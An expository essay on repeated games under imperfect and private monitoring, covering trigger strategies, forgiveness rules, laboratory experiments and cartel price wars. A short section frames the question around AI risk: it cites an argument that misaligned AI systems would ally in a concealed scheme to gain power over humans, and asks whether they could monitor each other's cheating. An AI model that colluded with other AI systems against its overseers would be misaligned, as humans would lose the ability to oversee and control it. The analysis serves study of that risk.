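# Imperfect and private monitoring as a limit on cooperation among AI agents in repeated games

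## What must partners see for repeated dealing to sustain cooperation?

A repeated game is game theory's basic model of a long-term relationship. The same players face the same choice round after round, and each can base its choice on what it has learned about the others' past conduct. Economists use the model to study cartels, informal insurance and dealings between firms and their suppliers, and biologists use it to study reciprocal altruism. In these settings, a party that would cheat in a single encounter may hold back because a cheated partner can retaliate later.

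Retaliation depends on what players learn about one another's actions, which game theorists call monitoring. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, write that cooperation requires both monitoring, so that future play can respond to past actions, and patience, so that players care about the response. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6* of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that punishments must be credible, meaning that the punishers must want to carry them out when the time comes.

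### The stage game and the value of the future

The stage game is the single interaction that the players repeat. Here it is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. The standard payoffs are these, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
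| **Player defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both players would be better off if both cooperated, since each would get 1 instead of 0.

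Repetition does not sustain cooperation when the game is played a fixed and known number of times. In the last round, neither player has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Play in the second-to-last round therefore cannot change what happens in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, treat this as the classic case of a finite horizon destroying cooperation. They also show that a small chance of facing a "crazy" player, one that follows a plan of cooperation and punishment regardless of its interest, can restore cooperation in a long finite game. Most of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that there is no known last round.

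Each player in such a game has a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *Infinitely Repeated Games* that δ can be interpreted in two ways. A player with δ = 0.9 may be slightly impatient, or it may care about all rounds equally but face a 10 per cent chance after each round that the game ends.

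To compare streams of payoffs with single-round payoffs, theorists multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ. A player that receives u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has the average payoff

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

so that a player receiving 1 in every round has an average of exactly 1. Seen from any given round, the average splits into two parts: today's payoff with weight 1 − δ, and the continuation payoff, which is the value of the game from the next round on, with weight δ. Rewards and punishments are changes in the continuation payoff.

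### Grim trigger when every action is visible

Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every past action without error. Suppose both players follow grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the first sign of defection and then defect forever.

A player that keeps to this strategy receives 1 in every round, for an average of 1. A player that defects receives 2 in that round. Its partner sees the defection and defects from the next round on, and the best the first player can then do is to defect as well, for 0 in every later round. Its average is

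(1 − δ) · 2 + δ · 0 = 2(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if 1 ≥ 2(1 − δ), that is, if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, a defector gets 0.2 instead of the 1 it would get by cooperating. At δ = 0.4, it gets 1.2, so it does better by defecting.

The threat is also credible. Once both players are defecting, a player that cooperated alone would lose 1 in that round and change nothing afterwards. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect (or simply "perfect") equilibrium, meaning that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points that follow a defection. This stricter requirement excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

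No other punishment can sustain permanent cooperation at a lower δ than grim trigger can. A player can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by defecting in every round, and grim trigger already holds a defector to that payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin report the same threshold for their version of the prisoner's dilemma. Players defect in every round of every equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, but many other equilibria, including grim trigger, appear at once when δ reaches 1/2.

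All of this depends on the partner seeing the defection. If the partner learned nothing, it would go on cooperating, and at any discount factor the defector would average 2, compared with 1 for cooperating. Even a player that cares a great deal about the future has no reason to cooperate if defecting doesn't change how its partner will act.

### The folk theorem, and where its proof needs sight

The folk theorem extends the grim trigger result from one outcome in one game to a very large class of outcomes and games. Game theorists knew an early version in the 1950s, before anyone had published it, hence the name. That version used Nash equilibrium, and its punishment, in which the others hold down a deviator's payoff forever, might hurt the punishers so much that they would not carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the result with discounting for perfect equilibrium, which requires that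 players be willing to carry out their punishments.

Two terms are needed to state it. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the outcomes of the stage game yields it. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. For two players the theorem then runs as follows: take any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than its reservation value. There is some level of patience, short of δ = 1, above which a perfect equilibrium exists with exactly those average payoffs. (Fudenberg and Maskin assume for convenience that the players can coordinate on a public random event, such as a coin toss that both observe.)

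With the standard payoffs, both reservation values are 0, so patient players can sustain mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 1 each, but also unequal outcomes. For example, if both cooperate four-fifths of the time, and for the remaining fifth the same player defects by agreement while the other cooperates, their average payoffs are 1.2 and 0.6. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every discount factor. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that players will reach it.

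The proof for two players constructs strategies with two phases. The players start in phase A, where they take the agreed actions. If either deviates, they move to phase B, where each plays the action that holds the other to its reservation value. Phase B lasts a fixed number of rounds, after which they return to phase A, and any deviation during phase B restarts it. Phase B must be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that completing it and returning to cooperation is better than receiving the reservation value forever.

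In the prisoner's dilemma, phase B is mutual defection. A player that cheats once receives 2, then 0 for n rounds, then 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of 2(1 − δ) + δⁿ⁺¹. At δ = 0.9, one round of punishment leaves the cheat with 1.01, slightly more than the 1 it would have had by cooperating. Two rounds leave it with 0.93, which is low enough to deter cheating. At δ = 0.6, the punishment has to last three rounds. Players never carry out these punishments in equilibrium, because with perfect monitoring nobody deviates.

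In this construction, play changes "after any deviation", so both players must detect a deviation in the round it occurs. They must also enter and leave phase B together, which requires each to know that the other has detected the same deviation. A player that began punishing on its own would itself look like a deviator.

With three or more players, everyone must also know who deviated, because that determines whom to punish and whom to reward. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, the other players keep the deviator's payoff low for long enough to cancel its gain, then receive a small permanent bonus for having punished it. The deviator gets no bonus, so the stage game must allow the players' payoffs to vary separately, a condition known as full dimensionality.

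Even this proof has to deal with some conduct that nobody can see. In some games the harshest punishment requires the punisher to randomise between actions. The other players see which action it took but not the probabilities it used, so it could favour whichever action suited it best without being detected. Fudenberg and Maskin adjust the punisher's later payoffs to cancel any advantage from choosing one prescribed action over another. This leaves the punisher indifferent between them and willing to randomise as required. Only an action outside the prescribed set starts a new punishment. The theory of private monitoring also uses this technique of making a player indifferent when others cannot detect its deviations.

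### Perfect, public and private monitoring

In the general model, the actions in a round determine the probability of each signal, and each player observes its own signal. Wolitzky sorts the possibilities into three kinds.

Under perfect monitoring, each player's signal is the full list of actions. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road come close to this, since each can read the other's posted price.

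Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of one another's actions. Wolitzky's example, from a 1984 model by Green and Porter, is a group of firms that each decide how much to produce and then all observe the same market price. The price drops if one of them floods the market, but also when demand is weak, so no firm can be sure why it fell.

With private monitoring, each player sees its own signal but not the others'. In an example that goes back to Stigler in 1964, firms set their prices in secret and each observes only its own sales. Poor sales may mean that a rival has undercut the firm or that demand was low, and the rival does not know how much the firm sold. Other examples are an employer's subjective assessment of a worker's output (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 8*) and trade in goods of uncertain quality (Kandori 2001, *Introduction to Repeated Games with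 Private Monitoring*).

When signals are noisy, theorists usually read the numbers in the payoff table as expected payoffs. If they were actual payoffs, a cooperating player who received −1 instead of 1 could infer that its partner had defected. Under the usual reading, a player's actual payoff in a round depends only on its own action and the signal, so the player learns nothing from it beyond what it already knows from the signal. For instance, a firm's profit depends on its own output and the market price, so once the firm knows the price, it learns nothing more about its rivals from its profit.

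Public and private signals can be equally noisy, but players share only the public ones. When the market price falls, every firm knows that it fell and that the others know it too, so the firms can change their conduct together, even if they are mistaken about the cause. A firm that sees only its own sales fall must guess what its rival has seen and how the rival will interpret any retaliation. Kandori traces the mathematical difficulty of private monitoring to this lack of common information.

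*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same stage game under perfect, public and private monitoring. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three conditions, but their strategies were more complex and more lenient when signals were noisy than under perfect monitoring.

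### Signals that are wrong, late or anonymous

A signal can fall short of perfect monitoring in several ways, and these need separate treatment because they damage cooperation by different routes.

Signals about what partners did can be wrong. A false alarm suggests defection when everyone cooperated, so players who kept to the agreement are punished. A defection can also produce a reassuring signal, which weakens the deterrent.

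Information about a partner's actions can arrive late. An annual audit may establish exactly who took what, but by then the culprit has had the use of the money for months. The detection lag is the number of rounds between a defection and the first reaction to it, and the defector collects gains throughout. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) studies delay alone, in a model where players observe one another's actions without error but only after a fixed, finite delay, which may differ between pairs of players. The folk theorem still holds in this model because sufficiently patient players can wait for accurate information, though the delay may still matter a good deal to less patient players.

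A signal can also fail to show who is to blame. A shop till that is short at closing time shows promptly and accurately that money is missing, but not which of the three people who used it is responsible. In Wolitzky's version, two partners have only a signal about their joint result, so a bad result counts equally against both. If there were a separate signal for each partner, the one who appeared to have shirked could compensate the other. With only the joint result, making one partner pay the other after a bad result strengthens the first partner's reason to work but weakens the second's. Each partner knows whether it did its own work, but the other cannot check its word, so they have no agreed basis for deciding who should pay.

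Any of these defects can occur with public or with private signals, and a single signal can have all of them.

### Why the question arises for AI systems

Some writers on AI risk expect misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of humans, to ally with one another. One proposal for preventing this is to play the systems off against each other. It assumes that AIs misaligned with humanity are probably misaligned with one another too. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would ally against humans despite such differences, although a reply predicts that partially aligned systems would form a coalition closer to humanity. The alliance the essay describes would be a joint scheme, meaning a concealed effort by several AI systems to gain power at humans' expense, in which each could cheat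 the others. Because its members would have different goals, they would have to rely on the threat of retaliation unless they could bind themselves in some other way. Each would then need to notice when another cheated.

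## How does noise wear down punishment strategies?

Noisy signals produce false alarms, so players who would never have to punish under perfect monitoring will sooner or later punish a partner who kept to the agreement. How much cooperation this destroys depends on the rule the players follow.

The calculations below use the standard payoffs, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. If two players cooperate equally often, each one's average payoff therefore equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. Monitoring is private. Each player reads its partner's action correctly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise sees the opposite action, and the two players' errors are independent.

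### Grim trigger

Two players that use grim trigger keep cooperating as long as neither misreads the other. If each has a 5 per cent chance of error per round, the chance of an error-free round is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so mutual cooperation lasts an average of 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10 rounds. The chance of 20 rounds without an error is 13 per cent. After the first false alarm, one player defects for good, the other almost always notices within a round or two, and cooperation ends. Lowering the error rate to 1 per cent delays the breakdown to about 50 rounds on average but does not prevent it.

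At δ = 0.9, the pair's average payoff is 0.56, compared with 1 without noise. Greater patience lowers the average further, to 0.10 at δ = 0.99, because the rounds after the breakdown count for more of the average.

The loss is similar when signals are public. In their 2015 working paper, Aoyagi and colleagues consider a version in which both players see the same two signals, one about each player's action, and defect forever once either signal is bad. If each signal is wrong with probability ε, the average payoff is

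(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δε(2 − ε)).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, this comes to 0.369.

### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat seems sturdier because it punishes an isolated defection only once. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016) cites Axelrod (1984) as showing that it was one of the most successful rules in round-robin tournaments. But when two players both use it, each can treat the other's punishment as a new offence.

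Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A misreads B's cooperation as defection. In the next round, A defects while B cooperates. In the round after that, A copies B's cooperation and B copies A's defection. They keep taking turns to defect until another error occurs, which may restore cooperation but may equally lead to mutual defection.

A Markov chain shows the long-run outcome. The pair is always in one of four states, labeled in the table by A's action and then B's (C for cooperation, D for defection). Each row gives the probabilities of the next state.

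| Current state | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| **CD** | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| **DC** | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| **DD** | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

Each column adds up to 1, as each row does, so if the four states are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Since the pair can move from any state to any other, play approaches this even spread wherever it starts. Each player then averages (1 − 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5, half the payoff from mutual cooperation.

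The columns add up to 1 at any error rate, so a smaller error rate leads to the same result, only later. If both players start by cooperating, the chance that a given player cooperates t rounds later is (1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ)/2. With 5 per cent errors, this chance falls to 54 per cent after 25 rounds. With 0.1 per cent errors, it takes about 1,300 rounds to fall as far. An impatient pair may hardly be affected at the lower rate. Even with 5 per cent errors, a pair with δ = 0.9 averages 0.76.

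A player can do better against tit-for-tat by never retaliating. Its partner then sees cooperation 95 per cent of the time and cooperates just as often, which gives the player 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9 in the long run instead of 0.5. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, also found that in most versions of the noisy game in their experiment, a player gained by cooperating unconditionally when everyone else played tit-for-tat.

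### Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after apparent cooperation and, with some fixed probability, after apparent defection. Kayaba and colleagues cite Molander (1985) and Nowak and Sigmund (1992) for early work on such rules, which biologists have used to explain how animals avoid conflict.

Suppose each player forgives half of the defections it sees. If its partner cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. If its partner defected, the probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. In the long run, the cooperation rate x must stay the same from one round to the next, so

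x = 0.975x + 0.525(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.525/0.55, or about 95 per cent. False alarms are as common as before, but most of the quarrels they start end within a round or two.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from errors in a different way. A player using it cooperates if both players took the same action in the last round, and otherwise defects. After a false alarm, one player defects while the other cooperates. Both see that their actions differed, so both defect in the next round. Their actions then match, so both return to cooperating. Fudenberg and colleagues trace the strategy's standing in evolutionary game theory to Nowak and Sigmund (1993).

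Each player cooperates with probability 0.95 after a round in which their actions matched, and with probability 0.05 after a round in which they differed. Actions differ only when exactly one player makes an error, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of the time. The long-run cooperation rate is therefore 0.905 × 0.95 + 0.095 × 0.05, or about 86 per cent.

### The price of forgiveness

So far both players have followed the same rule. The next table adds a player's long-run payoff from defecting in every round against a partner that follows the rule. If this is higher than the payoff when both follow the rule, the player gains by defecting.

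| Rule, with 5 per cent errors | Long-run payoff when both use it | Long-run payoff from always defecting against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Generous, forgives 10 per cent | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Generous, forgives 25 per cent | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Generous, forgives 50 per cent | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 2 |

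When two tit-for-tat players forgive one apparent defection in ten, their payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.76, and a player who always defects still does badly against them. But if they forgive half the time, either player could gain by switching to always defecting.

Win-stay, lose-shift also fails to deter defection at these payoffs, because a persistent defector can exploit it in about every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, without errors, the rule is an equilibrium only if δ exceeds 1/(b/c − 1), where b is the benefit of cooperation to the partner and c is the cost to the cooperator. The standard payoffs have b/c = 2, so δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If b/c is 4, a δ just over 1/3 is enough.

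For generous tit-for-tat the limit is easy to derive. A defection gains the player 1 at once. If the partner forgives with probability f, the defection lowers the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by (1 − 2ε)(1 − f), and the partner's cooperation is worth 2. Defecting therefore does not pay as long as

2δ(1 − 2ε)(1 − f) ≥ 1.

When the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the error rate is 5 per cent, the probability of forgiving a defection, f, can be at most 0.38. Above that, a player earns more by always defecting. At the limit, cooperation settles at 93 per cent. If two players forgive half the time instead, each earns an average of 0.96 per round, but a player that always defects against such an opponent earns 1.145.

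Kayaba and colleagues prove a general form of this condition. They measure retaliation by how much less often a player cooperates after a bad signal than after a good one. Generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only when this difference leaves the partner exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. When signals are less accurate, the difference must be larger, because a real defection is less likely to produce a bad signal.

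Noise therefore produces more false alarms and also forces players to respond to each alarm more harshly to deter cheating. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, an error rate of 20 per cent requires players to punish 93 per cent of the defections they see, and cooperation settles at 58 per cent. If the error rate is above about 22 per cent, even tit-for-tat, which punishes every defection a player sees, is too weak to deter cheating.

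In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested several remedies for noise in computer tournaments with random errors. Generous tit-for-tat did well against rules that made no allowance for noise. When the other rules had adapted to noise, a "contrite" version of tit-for-tat did better still, while win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. A contrite player that defects by accident does not respond to its partner's retaliation with another defection, which stops the cycle of retaliation without inviting exploitation.

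Contrition works for errors of execution, where a player means to cooperate, defects by accident and knows it. It doesn't help a player that has misread its partner, because that player believes its retaliation was justified.

### Experiments with noisy actions

Economists have run these games in the laboratory, usually with students playing for money. A fixed chance of another round serves as the discount factor.

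Fudenberg and colleagues recruited 384 subjects at Harvard and gave each game a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In the main treatments, the computer changed each intended move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Both players saw the resulting moves, but each learned only whether their own had been changed. Monitoring was therefore public, but players could not tell whether a partner who defected had meant to.

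The experimenters varied the ratio of benefit to cost, and for the highest ratio they also varied the error rate. These are the cooperation rates in the last four games of each session:

| Benefit/cost | Error rate | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% |
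| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% |

At a ratio of 2, where the payoffs are exactly double the standard payoffs, subjects cooperated about half the time although one move in eight went wrong. At the highest ratio, an error rate of 1/16 had no statistically significant effect on cooperation (82 versus 78 per cent), but doubling the error rate to 1/8 lowered cooperation by about 20 percentage points.

When the ratio was 1.5, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, but subjects still cooperated in more than half of their opening moves. The subjects who always defected earned the most.

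In the treatments where cooperation can be an equilibrium, subjects protected it by being slow to punish. With a benefit four times the cost, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 42 per cent of cases when there were no errors, 77 per cent when the error rate was 1/16, and 66 per cent when it was 1/8. Many explained afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. Consistent with this, the common cooperative strategies in the estimates waited for two or three defections before retaliating. One example is "tit-for-two-tats", which defects only after two defections in a row. The researchers found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in the main treatments, even where it was an equilibrium.

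Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that when the benefit-to-cost ratio was highest and the error rate was 1/8, the patient strategy tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points per game against the strategies that subjects actually used, compared with 21.0 for always defecting. Nearly a quarter of subjects still seem to have always defected. The researchers suggest that people who expect defection and never try cooperating have little chance to find out that they are wrong.

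Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium, however. A player that alternates between defection and cooperation can exploit it, because without errors that player never defects twice in a row and so is never punished. Opening with a defection and then playing tit-for-two-tats would also have earned slightly more than any strategy in common use, but subjects did not do this. Lenient players therefore succeeded partly because their partners did not test how much defection they would tolerate.

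A 2016 replication by Camerer and colleagues, the only one listed for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's replication atlas, found a significant effect in the same direction as the original experiment.

Evidence on how public noise affects cooperation varies more across experimental designs. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) gave both players the same signal on a continuous scale, which could not show which of them had defected. Cooperation over all rounds fell steadily as noise increased, with no sign that small amounts left it unchanged.

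### Public and private signals in the laboratory

Aoyagi and colleagues assigned 206 subjects at New York University to perfect, public or private monitoring, and each round had a 9/10 chance of being followed by another. In the two noisy treatments, each signal was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Under public monitoring, subjects saw the signals about both players, while under private monitoring they saw only the signal about their partner. The researchers also randomised payoffs under perfect monitoring, so that differences in risk could not explain differences in behaviour.

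In the last four games, subjects cooperated in 46 per cent of choices under perfect monitoring, 58 per cent under public monitoring and 46 per cent under private monitoring. The difference between public and perfect monitoring was statistically significant, but the difference between public and private monitoring was not. The cooperation under private monitoring is surprising because, in theory, any cooperation under private signals requires an intricate mixture of strategies. In the first round of the private treatment, the cooperation rate was 26 percentage points higher than a statistical model fitted to earlier experiments predicts for a one-shot game with the same payoffs.

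Under private monitoring, where the two players had no shared information, they still took the same action in 66 per cent of rounds, compared with about 72 per cent in the other two treatments. After the first round, the rate under private monitoring was about 12 points higher than it would have been if they had chosen independently at the same overall rates.

Under perfect monitoring, subjects' most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which both retaliate after one defection. In the private treatment, an estimated 20 per cent of subjects kept a running score instead. The score starts at 0, goes up by one after a good signal and down by one after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates as long as the score is not negative. Such a player keeps cooperating after an isolated bad signal from a partner with a good record, but stops cooperating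 with a partner whose signals are mostly bad.

The favourable result for private signals may depend on the payoffs. In this experiment, the benefit of cooperation was 3.8 times its cost. A later experiment, *Private Monitoring Revisited*, tried several payoff tables and found that people cooperated more with public than with private signals only when the ratio of benefit to cost was low. After every game, subjects in the New York experiment also saw the full record of both players' actions and signals, which private monitoring normally rules out. They could therefore learn from one game to the next how often a bad signal had misled them.

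### Retaliation when signals are poor

Kayaba and colleagues tested whether people retaliate more when signals are less accurate, as the equilibrium condition requires. In 2006, 108 students in Tokyo played games with private signals that were right 90 per cent of the time in some games and 60 per cent in others. The chance of another round was 29/30, and the benefit of cooperation was 5.5 times its cost. These values make a cooperative equilibrium possible even with the less accurate signals.

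Subjects cooperated in 67 per cent of choices with the good signals and 36 per cent with the poor ones. Their retaliation ran opposite to the theory:

| Signal accuracy | Drop in cooperation after a bad signal: equilibrium | Drop in cooperation after a bad signal: observed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 points | 51 points |
| 60% | 94 points | 17 points |

With good signals, people punished about twice as hard as deterrence required, so they lost more cooperation to false alarms than necessary. With poor signals, they punished far too little to deter defection. On a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round, defecting in this game immediately gained a player 0.22. At the observed rates of retaliation, it reduced the player's payoff in the next round by about 0.48 when signals were good, but only about 0.04 when they were poor.

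Kayaba and colleagues point out that the complexity of the equilibrium strategy can't explain the shortfall, because with the poor signals that strategy is almost exactly tit-for-tat. Only a minority of subjects ignored the signals. Most of the rest responded to them, but too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner.

The two experiments led to different conclusions about how people forgive. Kayaba and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of their subjects used some form of tit-for-tat when signals were accurate, mostly versions that reacted to a single bad signal only some of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues considered this possibility for their own data but concluded that most subjects were waiting for further defections. The two patterns can look alike in short records of play, and the experiments differed in payoffs, error rates, the length of the games and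 whether signals were public. Kayaba and colleagues' results are also some evidence against the idea that people make up for bad information by collecting more of it. Strategies that wait for several bad signals made up about 21 per cent of the total when signals were accurate and almost none when they were inaccurate.

All these subjects faced a mild form of the monitoring problem. They knew how often signals were wrong, and errors occurred at random, regardless of what a player did. Players couldn't choose a defection that looked like cooperation, or one whose effects would show only many rounds later. The experiments measure how people cope with accidental noise, but not how they cope with a partner who tries to hide defections.

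In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, the errors in the two players' signals were also independent. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) have since studied strategy choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with correlated signals, where the degree of correlation depends on what both players do. Correlation matters because it lets a player that receives a bad signal infer something about what its partner has seen.

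## What can be sustained when everyone sees the same noisy signal?

Players who share a noisy signal can start and end a punishment together, but false alarms still lower their payoffs. Patience removes almost all of this loss in games where the signal helps to show who defected, but in other games the loss stays the same however patient the players are.

### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel of firms that sell the same product and agree to restrict production to keep its price high. The firms see only the market price, so when it falls they cannot tell whether a member overproduced or demand was weak.

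The firms use a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its agreed quantity. When the market price falls below it, all of them switch to the larger quantities they would produce without an agreement. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, and then they return to the agreed quantities. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and a long enough war, the expected loss from a price war outweighs the gain from overproducing.

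No firm overproduces in this equilibrium, and the firms can work that out, so when the price falls they all know that weak demand is the reason. They start the price war anyway, because if they did not respond to low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. Once the war has begun, taking part is also each firm's most profitable response to its rivals producing the larger quantities.

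The cartel has to choose a trigger price. A high one lets weak demand set off many price wars, while a low one leaves more overproduction unpunished, so each war has to be harsher to deter it. Ellison (2022), in *Dynamic Competition*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that such a cartel should charge slightly less than the monopoly price. Because profit peaks at the monopoly price, a small cut costs the members almost nothing, but it makes cheating less tempting.

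### The railway cartel

Economists have tested the theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of three to five railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when American law still allowed cartels. The members hired a consultant, Albert Fink, who announced an official rate every week and paid people to count the loaded cars leaving Chicago. So each railroad knew how much grain the others carried, but not whether they had won that business with secret discounts.

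The official rate sometimes collapsed. In one week it fell from 35 cents per hundred pounds to 16, far more than any change in costs could explain. Earlier writers had taken such episodes as failed attempts to collude. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) considered whether they were instead price wars of the kind he and Green had described, which are part of a working agreement. He fitted a model of supply and demand to 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886 and rejected the hypothesis that shifts in costs and demand alone explained the prices. According to Ellison (2022), Porter estimated that price wars occurred in about 28 per cent of the weeks. The average rate was 16 cents in those weeks and 28 cents in the rest.

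The theory predicts that prices switch between high and low, that price wars come in unbroken spells, and that these wars follow events that look like cheating. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested the last two predictions and found some support for the theory. Price wars clearly came in spells, since a week of price war had about a 93 per cent chance of being followed by another. For a week of cooperation, the chance was about 97 per cent.

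The evidence on what started the price wars is weaker. They were somewhat more likely after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after an unexpected change in total demand, but both effects were only marginally significant. They were also too small to deter cheating, since a railroad that cheated could gain about 10 per cent in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. Ellison suggests that Fink may have reacted too mildly, which would have given the members good reason to cheat, or may have reacted to something missing from the data. Some weeks of suspiciously high demand suggest that railroads did cut their prices in secret. There were only 8 to 11 price wars to study, too few to show which explanation is right.

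Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added grain prices from Chicago and New York. They found that unexpected movements in New York grain prices triggered the cartel's unstable periods, while unusual market shares did not. This fits Green and Porter's account, in which a shock that affects everyone can start a price war even when no member has cheated.

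Other explanations are possible. *The JEC Revisited* attributes the cartel's frequent breakdowns to the railroads' heavy debts, and notes that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. Another study, *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, finds that rate cuts are partly explained by the entry of new railroads and the approach of spring, when the Great Lakes opened to cheaper shipping. The evidence for temporary price wars is strong, but because of these other explanations, the evidence that false alarms caused them is only moderate.

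### The cost of punishing everyone together

A simple model shows how much players must lose to false alarms. Two players see the same signal, which is either good or bad. It is bad with probability p if both cooperate and with a higher probability q if one defects. The players keep cooperating after a good signal and punish each other after a bad one, for instance by both defecting for several rounds.

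Let v be each player's average payoff under this arrangement, and let x be the amount by which a bad signal lowers each player's continuation payoff. While both cooperate, each gets 1 today and can expect v from the next round on, less x with probability p:

v = (1 − δ) · 1 + δ(v − px).

Defecting gains a player g today and raises the probability of a bad signal from p to q. It does not pay as long as

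(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(q − p)x.

Since every punishment lowers both players' payoffs, they do best with the smallest x that satisfies this condition, which is (1 − δ)g / (δ(q − p)). Putting it into the equation for v gives

v = 1 − pg/(q − p) = 1 − g/(l − 1),

where l = q/p is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more likely bad news is after a defection than after mutual cooperation.

The discount factor does not appear in the result because two effects of patience cancel exactly. Patient players give the future more weight, so a smaller reduction in the continuation payoff is enough to deter defection, but a reduction of a given size also matters more to them when it follows a false alarm. More patience therefore does not reduce the loss.

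With the standard payoffs, g is 1. Suppose that a bad signal has probability 0.1 when both players cooperate and 0.4 when one defects. Then l is 4, and the best payoff is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. To deter defection, a bad signal must reduce each player's future payoffs by a total of 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times the payoff from a round of cooperation. Bad signals still occur in one in ten rounds when both cooperate, so the players lose a third of the value of cooperation to punishment.

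The players can reach 2/3 only if they are patient enough. The harshest punishment is permanent defection, under which each player loses all of v, so x cannot be larger than v. In this example, that requires δ to be at least 5/6. At exactly 5/6, a single bad signal has to end cooperation forever. More patient players can resume cooperation after a period of mutual defection. Eight rounds are enough at δ = 0.9, and the number falls towards five as δ approaches 1. Cooperation lasts ten rounds on average before the next bad signal, so very patient players spend about ten rounds cooperating for every five they spend punishing.

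The same calculation for other signals gives these results:

| Chance of bad signal, both cooperate | Chance of bad signal, one defects | Likelihood ratio l | Best payoff | Lowest δ that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

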